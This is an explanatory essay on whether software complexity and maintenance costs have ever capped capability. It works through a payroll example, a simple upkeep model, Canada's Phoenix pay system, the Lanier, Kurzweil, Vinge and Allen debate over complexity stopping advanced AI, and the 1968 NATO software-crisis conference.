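# Did software complexity and maintenance burden ever put a ceiling on capability?

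## What would count as a ceiling caused by complexity?

Large programs run to millions of lines of source code, the text that programmers write. Since the 1960s, when a NATO conference met to discuss problems with large systems, critics have argued that software grows too complex to build, maintain or trust. Since about 2000, some have argued that the same problem would stop advanced AI. People have meant several different things by "stop", so whether complexity ever stopped anything depends on which meaning is used.

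### A payroll program

In its first year, a payroll program for one company might multiply hours by an hourly rate and subtract tax. Its programmers divide the code into *modules*, parts that each do one job: reading timesheets, calculating gross pay, calculating tax, or printing payslips. The tax module uses the gross-pay module's output, so it has a *dependency* on that module, and a change to gross pay may force a change to tax. *Complexity* is how many parts a program has and how far a change in one affects the others.

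New rules then arrive every year, starting with overtime, followed by a union agreement with its own overtime rate, and then parental leave that counts towards the pension but not towards overtime. Any new rule may interact with any old one. Ten rules form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the rules roughly quadruples the combinations that somebody might have to consider. In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1986) observed that a program's complexity generally increases much faster than its size, though he gave no measurements. Good modules reduce this effect. *SWEBOK v4*, a standard reference guide to software engineering, defines modularity as the degree to which a system consists of independent components, so that changing one has little impact on the others. If each of the twenty rules has its own module and passes on a single figure, nobody has to consider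 most of the 190 pairs.

*Maintenance* is all work on a program after its first release: fixing faults, adapting it to new surroundings and adding functions. According to *SWEBOK v4*, over 80% of this work is enhancement and adaptation rather than repair. *Estimating Software Maintenance* (Mukhija, 2003) reports a survey of 487 business data-processing installations, published by Barry Boehm in 1981, in which emergency fixes and debugging took 21.7% of the effort and improvements for users took 41.8%. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969) quotes Edsger Dijkstra at the NATO conference insisting on the difference between adapting to a changing problem and correcting blunders.

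A large maintenance bill may be a sign of success. As Brooks pointed out, users who like a program invent new uses for it, and a useful program outlives the machine it was written for. Judy, Doswell and colleagues (2017) write in *Estimating System Software Sustainment Costs* that maintenance may account for as much as 70% of the lifetime cost of US military software, and that most of a system's mission capability is developed during that phase. Much of the maintenance money therefore pays for capability.

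Some of the maintenance burden is waste, though. Suppose a second union signs an agreement and, to meet a Friday deadline, a programmer copies the overtime code and edits the copy. This works, but every later change in overtime law needs two edits, and someone has to remember that the copy exists. This extra work, caused by earlier shortcuts, is *technical debt*. The metaphor comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), which compared releasing first-draft code to borrowing. It speeds things up if the team soon repays the debt with a rewrite, but otherwise the team pays interest in the form of slower work. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (2026) adds that the debt is a problem only if somebody plans to change the affected code, so a payroll program whose rules never changed could carry any amount of it. Real payroll rules keep changing,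 and after fifteen years of hurried edits our program will probably show *software rot*, the tendency of much-modified software to become harder to change. If the company still depends on the program and can neither alter nor replace it cheaply, it has become a *legacy system*.

Brooks also drew the distinction that organises most of the later argument. *Essential complexity* is difficulty that lies in the problem, and *accidental complexity* is difficulty that tools and methods add. The two unions' different overtime rates are essential. The duplicated code is accidental, and so is any fiddling with machine registers that a better programming language would spare the programmer. (From this he argued that no single new tool would bring a tenfold gain within a decade.)

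In a real payroll system, much of the difficulty can come from the pay rules. When Canada's federal government replaced its 40-year-old pay system with one called Phoenix in 2016, programmers had to encode more than 80,000 pay rules from more than 105 collective agreements, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). To do so, they added over 200 custom-built programs to a commercial product. Ten years later, much of this complexity remained. The Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system* describes slow progress in simplifying the rules, on which the government and the unions had yet to agree. The department responsible was therefore building extensions to Phoenix's successor, at an estimated cost of at least $4 million a year. Programmers could not remove that complexity by writing better code,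 but the government and the unions could by negotiating, so "essential" here means essential given what the customer demands.

### Four things people mean by a ceiling

*Capability* is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can do. A *hard ceiling* is a level of capability that no system of a given kind can exceed, however much anyone spends on it. Payroll software would have a hard ceiling if, beyond some number of rules, no budget were large enough to build a program that pays people correctly.

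In a *slowdown*, capability keeps rising, but each gain takes more work than the last. The second union agreement took a week to add, and the twentieth takes six months but still gets added.

A *local stall* is a narrower kind of ceiling, in which one system or organisation can no longer extend its software while others go further. Cunningham had this in mind when he warned that unresolved technical debt can bring whole engineering organisations to a standstill. He thought his own small team had avoided this by rewriting mature parts of its program many times.

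A *reliability limit* applies when a system can do a task but fails too often to be trusted with it. If a payroll program handles every rule but still gets one payslip in fifty wrong, the company will keep its clerks.

People arguing about complexity often confuse local stalls, slowdowns, reliability limits and hard ceilings. For example, someone describes a firm that can no longer extend its software, which is a local stall, and concludes that software in general can go no further, which would require a hard ceiling. Yet a competitor may be running twice as many rules. A slowdown changes schedules and budgets, and a reliability limit determines where people will use a system, but only a hard ceiling would justify saying that some level of capability will never arrive.

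### Three questions to ask of any case

If later systems of the same kind went beyond an earlier limit, that limit was not a hard ceiling, however final it felt to the people stuck at it. If none did, the case is still open, because people may have had no reason to try. For a reliability limit, the test is whether later systems doing the same job failed less often.

If a program grows more slowly each year while its team and budget expand, complexity may be the cause, though another possibility is that users have run out of things to ask for. If growth stops after half the programmers leave, that isn't evidence that complexity caused it.

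*Was complexity the cause, rather than money, management or hardware?* This is usually the hardest question to answer, because troubled projects tend to have several problems at once. Phoenix had 80,000 rules, but the government had also cut about 1,200 pay advisers in 46 departments and agencies and replaced them with 460 at a new central office, expecting the software to make up the difference. An error in someone's pay could start in Phoenix's calculations or in late or mistaken data entry. Outstanding pay requests at the central office had already risen from 41,774 to 95,589 in the year before the launch, as departments handed over their files, and they reached 494,534 by June 2017. The Auditor General of Canada did not examine the decisions that led to the launch, so we can't tell from these figures how much complexity was to blame. But they are a reason to doubt any account that mentions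 only the rules, as is the fact that the previous system served the same public service for decades, with advisers doing many of the steps by hand.

### A simple model of the maintenance burden

The most natural argument for a ceiling is that every line of code needs some upkeep, so as a program grows, upkeep takes more of the team's time until none is left for new work. A small model with hypothetical numbers makes this argument exact.

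Let *L* programmers maintain a program of *S* lines. Each line needs *m* programmer-years of upkeep a year, so upkeep occupies *mS* programmers. Whoever is left over writes new code at a rate of *p* lines a year each. The program then grows at the rate

dS/dt = p(L − mS)

Growth stops when upkeep occupies the whole team, which happens at *S* = *L*/*m*. For a program that starts from nothing, the size after *t* years is

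S(t) = (L/m)(1 − e^(−pmt))

Suppose there are 100 programmers, each able to write 10,000 new lines a year or maintain 50,000 existing ones. Together they can maintain at most 100 × 50,000, or 5 million lines. At first the team adds a million lines a year. After five years the program has about 3.2 million lines, and 63 programmers only do maintenance. The other 37 add only about 370,000 lines a year, a slowdown that would feel to the team much like reaching the limit.

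Changing one number at a time shows what the wall depends on.

| Change | Limit (million lines) | Size after five years (million lines) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3.2 |
| Half the upkeep per line | 10 | 3.9 |
| Twice the programmers | 10 | 6.3 |
| Each programmer writes new code twice as fast | 5 | 4.3 |

A fixed team with fixed methods has a ceiling, which moves when the team or the methods change. Halving upkeep doubles the ceiling, though the benefit takes longer to appear than it does with hiring. Writing new code faster brings the team to the ceiling sooner but doesn't raise it. If the staff grows steadily, there is no ceiling. With 5% more programmers each year, the program settles towards 40,000 lines per programmer and from then on also grows at 5% a year.

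One maintainer per 50,000 lines is a defensible round number. In *Software Maintenance Data Collection and Estimating Challenges* (2012), Wallshein, Rosa and colleagues, who worked on cost estimates for the US Air Force and Navy, listed "30 KSLOC per maintainer" (30,000 lines of source code) among the apocryphal rules of thumb they wanted to replace with data. The figures from Boehm that Mukhija reproduces average 32,000 lines per maintainer and range from 3,000 to 132,000, depending on the type of application. In the model, that range limits a team of 100 to between 300,000 and 13.2 million lines. Boehm's maintainers also spent much of their time on improvements, which the model counts as new code. Only 40 to 50% of maintenance effort went on preserving a program's existing value, so a person doing only upkeep full-time would cover roughly 64,000 to 80,000 lines. However, the average program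 in the survey had 48,000 lines and one or two maintainers, far fewer than the model's team of 100.

The assumption that *m* is constant is weaker than the value chosen for it. Judy and colleagues collected data on 56 US Army systems and concluded that no single cost relationship could cover them all. And if Brooks was right that complexity grows faster than size, upkeep per line should rise as the program grows. Suppose it rises in proportion to size and equals the earlier figure at 5 million lines. A team of 100 can still maintain at most 5 million lines, but doubling the team raises the limit only to about 7.1 million, and reaching 10 million takes 400 people. Growth slows, possibly severely, but a larger team can still maintain a larger program.

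The model produces a hard ceiling only if upkeep per line grows without bound at some finite size. One mechanism that could cause this is repairs that introduce new faults. Mukhija, drawing on the software economist Capers Jones, reports that on average about 7% of repairs in the US introduce a new defect. At that rate, clearing 100 faults takes about 108 repairs. At 20%, it takes 125. In the worst modules the rate approaches 100%, and the repairs never end. IBM found in the 1970s that 31 of the 425 modules in its IMS database product accounted for roughly 60% of customers' bug reports, while about 300 modules had none. Runaway repairs were therefore a real problem, but only in a small part of the program, and the recommended cure is to get rid of such modules.

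### Why lines of code are a poor measure of capability

The model measures program size in lines of code because lines are easy to count and most historical data uses them too. But people care about what a program can do, and its line count and capability can each grow without the other.

A program can do the same work with less code. Brooks wrote that the idea behind a piece of software stays the same under many different representations. Programmers who notice two similar parts merge them into one. If our payroll program has three nearly identical overtime routines of 300 lines each, a programmer might replace them with one routine of 350 lines and a table of rates, removing 550 lines while paying everyone exactly as before. Moving to a higher-level language can shrink the program further by removing machine details that aren't part of the payroll problem.

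Code can also grow while capability stands still. Copying the overtime routine, for example, added code but no capability. Cleaning up a program can do the same. Automated restructuring tools make programs less complex and easier to maintain, but Mukhija notes that some restructured programs end up with about 10% more code. A chart of line counts would show growth even though the programs had no new functions.

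Estimators have tried to measure capability more closely with *function points*, which score a program by the inputs, outputs and stored data it handles, whatever the language. Function points are better for comparing payroll programs written in different languages, but they are too coarse for most repairs, which involve fewer than 25 statements, perhaps a quarter of a function point, because the counting rules don't allow fractions. Neither measure suits a *learned model*, a system whose behaviour comes from numbers set by training rather than rules written by people, because its abilities may change while the code that runs it barely does.

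The limit of *L*/*m* is a limit on lines, so a team that has reached it can still delete the 550 spare lines of overtime code and use the time it no longer spends maintaining them to add the next union's rules.

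## Who argued that software complexity would stop advanced AI, and how does the argument run?

In the 1990s several writers predicted that computers would overtake human intelligence within a few decades. They relied on *Moore's law*, the trend by which the computing power available at a given price doubles every year or two. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science, called the event the *Singularity*, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted dates for it.

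The objection that software would hold things up came from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, in 2000, and then from Vinge himself, in talks in 2005 and 2007. Neither set it out formally. Pieced together from what they wrote, it runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI needs much better software as well as faster hardware.
2. Much better software is larger and more complex software.
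3. The more complex a program becomes, the more it costs to extend it and keep it working.
4. That cost grows faster than hardware, tools and methods improve.
5. The difficulty lies in software as such, so neither a new kind of software nor a non-human programmer would escape it.
6. Therefore advanced AI will not arrive, or will arrive much later than hardware trends suggest.

Rising costs alone would only make advanced AI arrive "much later". A hard ceiling would require the cost to grow without limit before it arrives, and neither Lanier nor Vinge gave a reason why that should happen. In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published an argument that people often group with this one, but it concerns brain science and depends on different premises.

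### Lanier on brittle software

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that software hardly improved while computers got much faster. If machines were going to design their own successors, somebody would first have to write the software that started the process, and he saw no evidence that people could. (He admitted that he was being a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had got better.)

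He put much of the blame on *brittleness*, saying that software "breaks before it bends". One wrong instruction may stop a program altogether, whereas a bridge with a loose bolt usually still carries traffic. He argued that brittleness also causes the trouble with legacy code. As a program grows, its old parts dominate it more, and programmers spend more of their work on subtle incompatibilities between pieces first written in different contexts.

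Lanier's main illustration was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Around 1990 the indexing took about an hour. By 2000 he had a far faster laptop with a far larger disk, and he had to leave the program running overnight. Two of the reasons he gave have little to do with the program's complexity. Many algorithms take more than twice as long when the data doubles, and disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections used to read disks. If a disk holds a hundred times as much and the computer reads it ten times as fast, reading the whole disk takes ten times as long, even if the code hasn't changed. Lanier also blamed brittle legacy code and programmers working in a hurry, but he didn't say how much of the delay came from each cause. The example therefore supports the claim that faster hardware doesn't guarantee faster results, but it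 is weak evidence about whether programmers can keep extending a large program.

Lanier thought that if the Singularity scenarios were at all credible, no question mattered more to the future of mankind than whether software is unwieldy because of human error or by its nature. He leaned towards its nature, partly because of incentives. Making life easier for future programmers takes time and money, so each programmer tends to take shortcuts that make the code more brittle. Lanier suggested that non-human programmers might do the same.

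This is technical debt, and it could well tempt any programmer with a deadline. In the simple upkeep model, shortcuts raise the upkeep per line, but artificial programmers also enlarge the team, possibly greatly. The limit falls only if upkeep per line grows faster than the supply of programmers, and the incentive argument doesn't establish that.

Lanier also drew an analogy with evolution, though he claimed only "metaphorical support" for it. He observed that both computers and living things build up layers that change at different speeds, as when applications change quickly on top of an operating system that changes slowly. Some of his colleagues thought one fast layer was enough. Even if the world was stuck with the Linux operating system, they could run a neural network on it. As computing power grew with Moore's law, the network might grow until it had a flash of insight and rewrote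 the operating system.

Lanier doubted this because, in every example he knew of, a layer that could change fast couldn't change very much. Germs soon evolve resistance to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Programmers could quickly write a new Java applet (a small program that ran inside a web page), but it looked much like all the other quickly written applets.

This passage bears more directly than any other in the essay on the AI that companies later built, and it rests on a rule drawn from two examples. The rule would be disproved by a single fast layer that changed a great deal while the slow layer beneath it stayed the same. Lanier also assumed in the story that the network has to rewrite Linux to get any further. That would be true if the operating system limited the network's abilities, but he gave no reason to think it did.

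He instead expected "a planet of helpdesks", which extends the upkeep model from a team to the whole human race. If hardware kept improving for another twenty or thirty years and software stayed mediocre, maintenance would consume the efforts of almost every living person.

Even so, Lanier described a slowdown and a limit on reliability, not a hard ceiling on capability. He called it "essentially impossible" to get computers to do complex tasks in a way that is both reliable and modifiable, but added that people can approximate this at great expense. He also saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", which leaves open the possibility that somebody will make them.

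### Kurzweil's reply of 2001

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, agreed with Lanier that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, but disputed most of the rest of his argument. He argued that complex software need not be brittle, because programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in critical care hardly ever break down. Lanier had asked for software that is both reliable and easy to modify, and these examples show only reliability.

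Kurzweil answered the charge that software was standing still by arguing that it also improved exponentially, though more slowly than hardware. He said that teams of three or four people at his companies did in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people a year or more 25 years earlier. He estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. His team figures fit that estimate if three people working for three months (9 person-months) replaced a dozen working for a year (144 person-months), which is a sixteenfold gain, or four doublings in 25 years. But the comparison rests on his recollection of his own teams, and if four people took five months, the gain is only about sevenfold and the doubling time is closer to nine years.

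He also pointed out that a speech-recognition package with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000 in 1985, whereas by 2001 a $50 package had a 100,000-word vocabulary and could recognize continuous speech. Faster processors must account for part of this gain, so it can't show how much the software itself had improved.

The two men also disagreed about what an exponential trend proves. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, had pointed out that dinosaurs once grew larger and larger but never reached the moon. Kurzweil replied that each technology does reach a limit, but that engineers then pass it by moving to another, as they moved from vacuum tubes to transistors when they could shrink the tubes no further. His examples were all hardware, so they leave open whether programmers have made comparable jumps. We can answer that question from the history of programming methods.

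The part of Kurzweil's reply that has aged best is a few sentences about his own field, pattern recognition. The usual methods there were neural networks, statistical models and *genetic algorithms*, which breed and select candidate solutions. Kurzweil called these methods *self-organising* because they can produce subtle behaviour that their designer didn't write and can't predict. He wrote that they were no easy short cut to intelligence, but that they could make a system more complex without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic. On this view, much better software doesn't have to mean much more hand-written code. If Kurzweil was right, Lanier could be correct about everything he had observed in operating systems and word processors without this implying that AI would run into the same trouble.

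Lanier himself moved partly in this direction. In *The Gory Antigora* (2006), an essay for Cato Unbound, he repeated that software breaks before it bends, but limited the claim to software "as we know it". In his *New Yorker* essay *There is no AI* (2023), he wrote that many of the uses of AI he liked depend on computers becoming less rigid.

### Vinge's logarithm

A more precise version of the objection came from a man who expected the Singularity to happen. In slides for a conference in September 2005, Vinge (2005) asked what might prevent it, and suggested that Murphy's law might trump Moore's law. Perhaps, he wrote, the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system rises only in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware, meaning speed, bandwidth and memory. In symbols,

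E = k log₁₀ H

where *H* is the power of the hardware relative to some starting point, *E* is the greatest effectiveness that software can reach on it, and *k* is a constant.

Because a logarithm turns multiplication into addition, making hardware a thousand times more powerful raises *E* from k log₁₀ *H* to k log₁₀(1000*H*), which is k log₁₀ *H* + 3*k*. Every thousandfold gain in hardware therefore adds 3*k*, however good the software already was. If hardware doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold gain takes fifteen years, so *E* rises by 3*k* every fifteen years. Doubling a program's effectiveness requires squaring *H*. For example, a program running on a machine a million times more powerful than the starting point would need a machine a trillion times more powerful than the starting point to become twice as effective.

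Kurzweil's 2001 figures imply a different curve. If hardware power doubles every year and software productivity doubles every six years, then productivity grows as the sixth root of hardware power, and each thousandfold gain in hardware power multiplies productivity by about 3.2.

| Hardware gain | Software effectiveness on Vinge's law (in units of *k*) | Software productivity on Kurzweil's figures |
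|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 3 | 3.2 times |
| A millionfold | 6 | 10 times |
| A billionfold | 9 | 32 times |
| A trillionfold | 12 | 100 times |

The two columns measure different things, software effectiveness and programmer productivity, so only their shapes are comparable. Under Vinge's law, software becomes four times as effective when the hardware gain rises from a thousandfold to a trillionfold. On Kurzweil's figures, the same change makes programmers about 32 times as productive. Software lags far behind hardware on both curves, but only Vinge's law reduces exponential hardware growth to linear software growth.

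Vinge gave no derivation and no unit of effectiveness, so nobody can test the formula as it stands. Something like it is true for some problems, though. If a program has to try every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work. A computer that gets through 30 choices in an hour will manage about 40 if it becomes a thousand times faster, and about 50 if it becomes a million times faster, which matches Vinge's pattern. For most jobs, the work grows more slowly than this. If it grows with the square of the amount of data, a machine that is a thousand times faster can handle about 32 times as much data in the same time. Vinge's law would therefore hold for software in general if writing more effective programs were like an exhaustive search with no short cuts, but programmers spend much of their time finding short cuts.

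The law has no upper limit either. Software keeps improving as long as hardware does, so the formula by itself describes only a slowdown. In a second talk, Vinge added what the argument needed for progress to stop.

### The Age of Failed Dreams

In his Long Now Foundation talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described a future in which people never work out how to "do the software". He called its early years the Age of Failed Dreams and listed the symptoms. The scenario is unusually easy to check because most of these symptoms are things somebody could look up.

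| Symptom | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Creating software remains a job for software engineering | How people produce new programs |
| Projects meant to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly | Failure rates, for projects of similar size |
| Some failures go so deep that no amount of money can disguise them, and the owners can only walk away | Cancelled projects and the sums written off |
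| Large, fully automatic systems fail spectacularly, as when one bug brings a dozen aircraft to the same point | Accident records before and after automation |
| Demand for advanced hardware falls, and manufacturers slow down with no physical barrier in sight | Chip sales and the pace of new designs |
| Basic research in materials stagnates, partly for lack of new computers | Research that depends on simulation |
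| Simple, regular hardware such as data storage is the last to stagnate | Progress in storage compared with processors |
| Very large databases exist without software to exploit them properly | What people can do with stored data |
| Strong AI fails to arrive, and so do advances that depend on it | Tests of AI systems |

The middle of the list supplies the mechanism that the logarithmic law lacked. Failed projects reduce demand for better hardware, because nobody can use it properly. Manufacturers then stop improving it, research that needs faster computers suffers, and Moore's law ends for economic reasons. Under a logarithmic law, once hardware stops improving, software does too.

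The symptoms aren't equally good evidence. Spectacular failures would occur whether or not Vinge's scenario was coming true, since organisations that attempt larger projects will have larger failures even if their success rate improves. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he could already point to failed projects at the FBI, in air traffic control and at the US tax authority. The prediction about hardware is a better test, because a collapse in demand with no physical barrier in sight would be hard to explain otherwise. Demand for advanced chips has since risen. The first symptom is too vague to settle much, because it depends on what counts as software engineering.

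Vinge was exploring a scenario he thought less likely than its opposite, so it doesn't show that he was a sceptic about AI. In a note at the start of the 2007 slides, meant for people who might come across them out of context, he wrote that he still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. He had said much the same in 2005.

### The complexity brake

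In October 2011 Allen and Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They too argued that hardware isn't enough. In a passage quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they wrote that running today's software faster would not bring about the Singularity, and that building smarter programs "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Kurzweil's timetable would require that understanding by about 2045, and they thought science had only begun to develop it.

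They expect it to take much longer because of the *complexity brake*. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. *The Complexity Brake* reproduces a paragraph that presents the brain as an extreme case. A computer contains billions of identical transistors, but evolution and environment have refined every structure and circuit in the brain individually, so the brain gets harder to understand as researchers learn more.

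Allen and Greaves's argument doesn't depend on code being hard to maintain. They could accept that programmers can extend a program forever at constant cost and still reach the same conclusion, because they argue that nobody would know what to program. Nor would a complete theory of the brain solve the problem of legacy code that Lanier describes. The two arguments share only the word "complexity" and the premise that hardware isn't enough.

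AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, lays out the argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015). Allen has to show that three ways of getting the software for human-level AI are all unlikely to succeed by 2045: gaining a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, duplicating brains, and building something equivalent from scratch. AI Impacts judged that Allen's article didn't offer enough support for its claims about the speed of progress. Knowing that progress is slow and that there is a long way to go isn't enough to determine whether human-level AI will arrive by a particular date.

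Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was playing on. He made three more substantial points, which *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* also quotes. He said that individual projects are unpredictable in the way that the molecules of a gas are, though the gas as a whole obeys the laws of thermodynamics. He argued that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns, because describing a separate design for every circuit would take hundreds of trillions of bytes and the genome holds only tens of millions. Finally, he said he had never proposed to copy a brain without understanding it. He wanted to learn how its parts process information and use that to speed up AI, though he noted that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain works.

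The comparison with a gas is weaker than it looks, because averages are predictable when they combine a huge number of small, independent events, and Allen and Greaves argued that brain science depends on a few large discoveries that come at irregular intervals. The genome argument is a better answer to the claim that every circuit is unique, because the genome limits the length of the brain's initial design. But a short design can still be hard to understand, and, as Kurzweil acknowledged, learning later adds a great deal to it.

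His remark about AI progressing without insight into the brain weakens the argument most, because it challenges the claim that understanding has to come first. Cannon (2011) built a reply on this point in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. If so, the complexity brake may be real and slow neuroscience without slowing AI. The point is also awkward for Kurzweil, whose own "game plan" in 2001 was to reverse-engineer the brain, with suitable hardware by 2020 and the software by around 2030.

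### Which premises history can test

| Premise | Who needs it | Who disputes it | What could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI needs better software, not only faster hardware | Lanier, Vinge, Allen and Greaves | None of them; Kurzweil agrees | Little to test |
| Much better software means more complex software | Lanier | Kurzweil | Whether AI systems gained ability by gaining hand-written code |
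| Complex programs cost more to extend | Lanier | Kurzweil, in part | Measurements of programs that grew over decades |
| That cost outruns better hardware, tools and methods | Lanier, Vinge | Kurzweil | Whether later projects succeeded at sizes where earlier ones failed |
| The difficulty is intrinsic to software | Lanier | Kurzweil | Trained systems, and programs written by AI |
| Human-level AI requires an understanding of cognition first | Allen and Greaves | Kurzweil, Cannon | Whether AI abilities ran ahead of brain science |

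Vinge's argument assumes less than Lanier's, because his law states a relation between hardware and software without saying what causes it. Lanier's conclusion depends on every premise in his argument. If complex programs take more work to extend, as the economist Robin Hanson has also argued under the name of rot, but tools improve faster than the difficulty increases, then software keeps growing and Lanier's conclusion fails. It also fails if AI needs only a modest amount of code. Other arguments for slow progress don't depend on code. For example, the writer Ramez Naam suggests in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that the difficulty of designing intelligence may grow faster than linearly.

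People have been building large programs since the 1950s, and that experience helps show whether such programs become harder to extend and whether better methods made up for it. It is much less useful for testing the premise that the difficulty is intrinsic to software. When Lanier wrote, human programmers working to human deadlines had produced nearly all existing software, so difficulties caused by human error would have looked much the same as difficulties caused by the nature of software.

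## What was the software crisis of the 1960s, and what did it stop?

In October 1968, more than fifty people from eleven countries met in Garmisch, Germany, for a NATO conference on "software engineering". The organisers chose the phrase to provoke, since it implied that programming lacked the theory and discipline of other kinds of engineering. Most attendees worked on *operating systems*, which share a computer's memory, disks and time among programs, or on *compilers*, which translate programming languages into machine instructions.

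Much of the talk was about three operating systems. OS/360 was IBM's main system for System/360, the family of computers announced in 1964. TSS/360 was IBM's system for *time-sharing*, in which many people use one computer at once from their own terminals. MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric were building Multics, also for time-sharing. All three were late, and some people at Garmisch thought nobody could properly build programs of this size.

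### What the figures showed

Computer makers supplied more standard software with each new machine. Robert McClure charted the amount for machines from 1956 to 1968, on a logarithmic scale that ran from 5,000 lines of code to 10 million. Naur and Randell, who edited the conference report, invited readers to extend the chart to 1975 and guess how many programmers that much software would need.

John Nash of IBM gave a breakdown of the size of an early version of OS/360, released at the start of 1966. It had 1,043 modules and 398,500 statements, an average of about 380 per module. Nearly half of the statements belonged to an assembler, two compilers and a sorting program, which left about 220,000 for the operating system itself. Edward David of Bell Labs quoted IBM's head, Thomas Watson, as saying that OS/360 had cost over $50 million a year during its preparation and taken at least 5,000 person-years.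 TSS/360 had reportedly taken about 1,000 person-years. David's cost figures were second-hand, but nobody in the published discussion disputed them.

John Harr, also of Bell Labs, had better evidence on whether larger programming jobs took more effort for each piece of code. His group had recorded the effort spent on four jobs for an electronic telephone exchange.

| Job | Programmers | Person-years | Words of program | Words per person-year |
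|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating the exchange | 83 | 101 | 52,000 | 515 |
| Maintaining the exchange's equipment | 60 | 81 | 51,000 | 630 |
| Compiler | 9 | 17 | 38,000 | 2,230 |
| Data assembler | 13 | 11 | 25,000 | 2,270 |

The two jobs with sixty or more programmers produced about a quarter as much code per person-year as the two small ones. Team size may not be the reason, because the large jobs produced programs that had to keep a live exchange running, while the small ones produced tools for programmers, which are easier to write and test. Another speaker, Paolo Ercoli, put the usual cost at about $5 per working instruction for familiar jobs of up to 15 person-years, and at up to $20 for very large operating systems. Albert Endres of IBM thought the cost could vary by a factor of 50.

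Estimates were also bad, but only for some projects. David said that people underestimated the effort by a factor of 2.5 to 4 when a task involved new software concepts, but that many estimates came within 10 to 30% when it resembled earlier tasks. McClure's chart of three Fortran compilers by one group showed that the group's estimates became more reliable as it gained experience. So at least part of the trouble came from novelty rather than size or complexity, although the largest systems of the 1960s were usually complex and novel too.

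McClure also gave managers a checklist of thirteen warning signs, such as a new system that will be "substantially superior" to the old one, or a debugging tool that isn't finished yet. Each sign that applied added 10% to the cost and a month to the schedule, except that hiring a new team added 30% and six months. If all thirteen applied, the cost would be about two and a half times the original estimate, the bottom of David's range.

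### How bad did the participants think it was?

One of David's papers came closest to describing a hard ceiling. He wrote that large projects typically used a "human wave" of hundreds of programmers over several years, and that the results had convinced some people of a drastic rule that a system four or five people can't complete within a year will never reach a satisfactory steady state. That would limit a software system to about five person-years of work. IBM had already put a thousand times as much work into OS/360, so the rule's supporters had to believe that OS/360 would never reach that state.

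David complained that no theory let programmers calculate limits on the size, performance or complexity of software, as Claude Shannon's theorems do for the amount of information a noisy channel can carry. He didn't claim to know of any such limit. Without such a theory, the participants could only generalise from the projects they had seen, and they had seen different ones.

J. N. Buxton of the University of Warwick said that small groups had written the good systems then in use, and that putting more than twenty programmers on a project was usually disastrous. Alan Perlis, who had won the first Turing Award, replied that the subject would die if people accepted this. He argued that some systems needed so many changes that only a large group could make them in a reasonable time, so the field had to learn to use hundreds of programmers, possibly thousands. Both could have been right in 1968,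 because Perlis was talking about what users would want and Buxton about results so far.

They also disagreed about how far the trouble extended. Kenneth Kolence, who ran a software company, disliked the word "crisis". He said that current theories and methods fell short for certain classes of system, but that sorting routines and payroll programs were not in crisis. R. C. Hastings worked with some fourteen large installations that used OS/360, and reported that their users were doing what they needed at a much lower cost than ever before and seemed reasonably satisfied. Douglas Ross of MIT answered that healthy arms and legs are no comfort to somebody having a heart attack. Hastings was an IBM employee, which is a reason for caution, but Buxton, who had no such interest, agreed that 99% of computers worked tolerably well. Buxton wanted to discuss the other 1% because it included systems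 such as air traffic control.

Several speakers described a gap between promises and results, which can widen even while results improve. McClure said that users of the IBM 7090 had been content for years with a simple operating system called FMS. Buyers of the newer SDS Sigma 7 got a substantially better one but complained loudly, because the manufacturer had promised them far more. A. G. Fraser similarly said that programmers across the industry were making great progress, but demand was growing a good deal faster.

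### Who called it a crisis?

Haigh (2010), in *Dijkstra's Crisis*, disputes nearly every part of the claim, often made in popular histories, that a broad gathering of the software world declared a crisis at Garmisch. He traces the conference to Algol, a programming language that an international committee had been developing since 1958. By 1968 the committee was splitting over a new version, Algol 68, which several prominent members thought a failure. Friedrich Bauer, who chaired the Garmisch conference, was a founder of the Algol project. Both editors of the conference report, Peter Naur and Brian Randell, belonged to the dissident group. By Haigh's count, 28 of the 53 full participants had contributed to Algol or to a language based on it.

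Haigh found nobody at Garmisch from a bank, an insurance company or a manufacturing firm, where most of the world's programmers worked. As far as he could tell, no participant had worked on OS/360 either, apart from its PL/1 programming language. This weakens the conference as evidence about large systems. Most of its gloomiest remarks about OS/360 came from outsiders, many of whom had made their names writing compilers in small teams. The editors also had an agenda, and they assembled the report from papers and summaries of the discussion. The report acknowledges on its opening page that the conference tended to "understress the achievements of the field".

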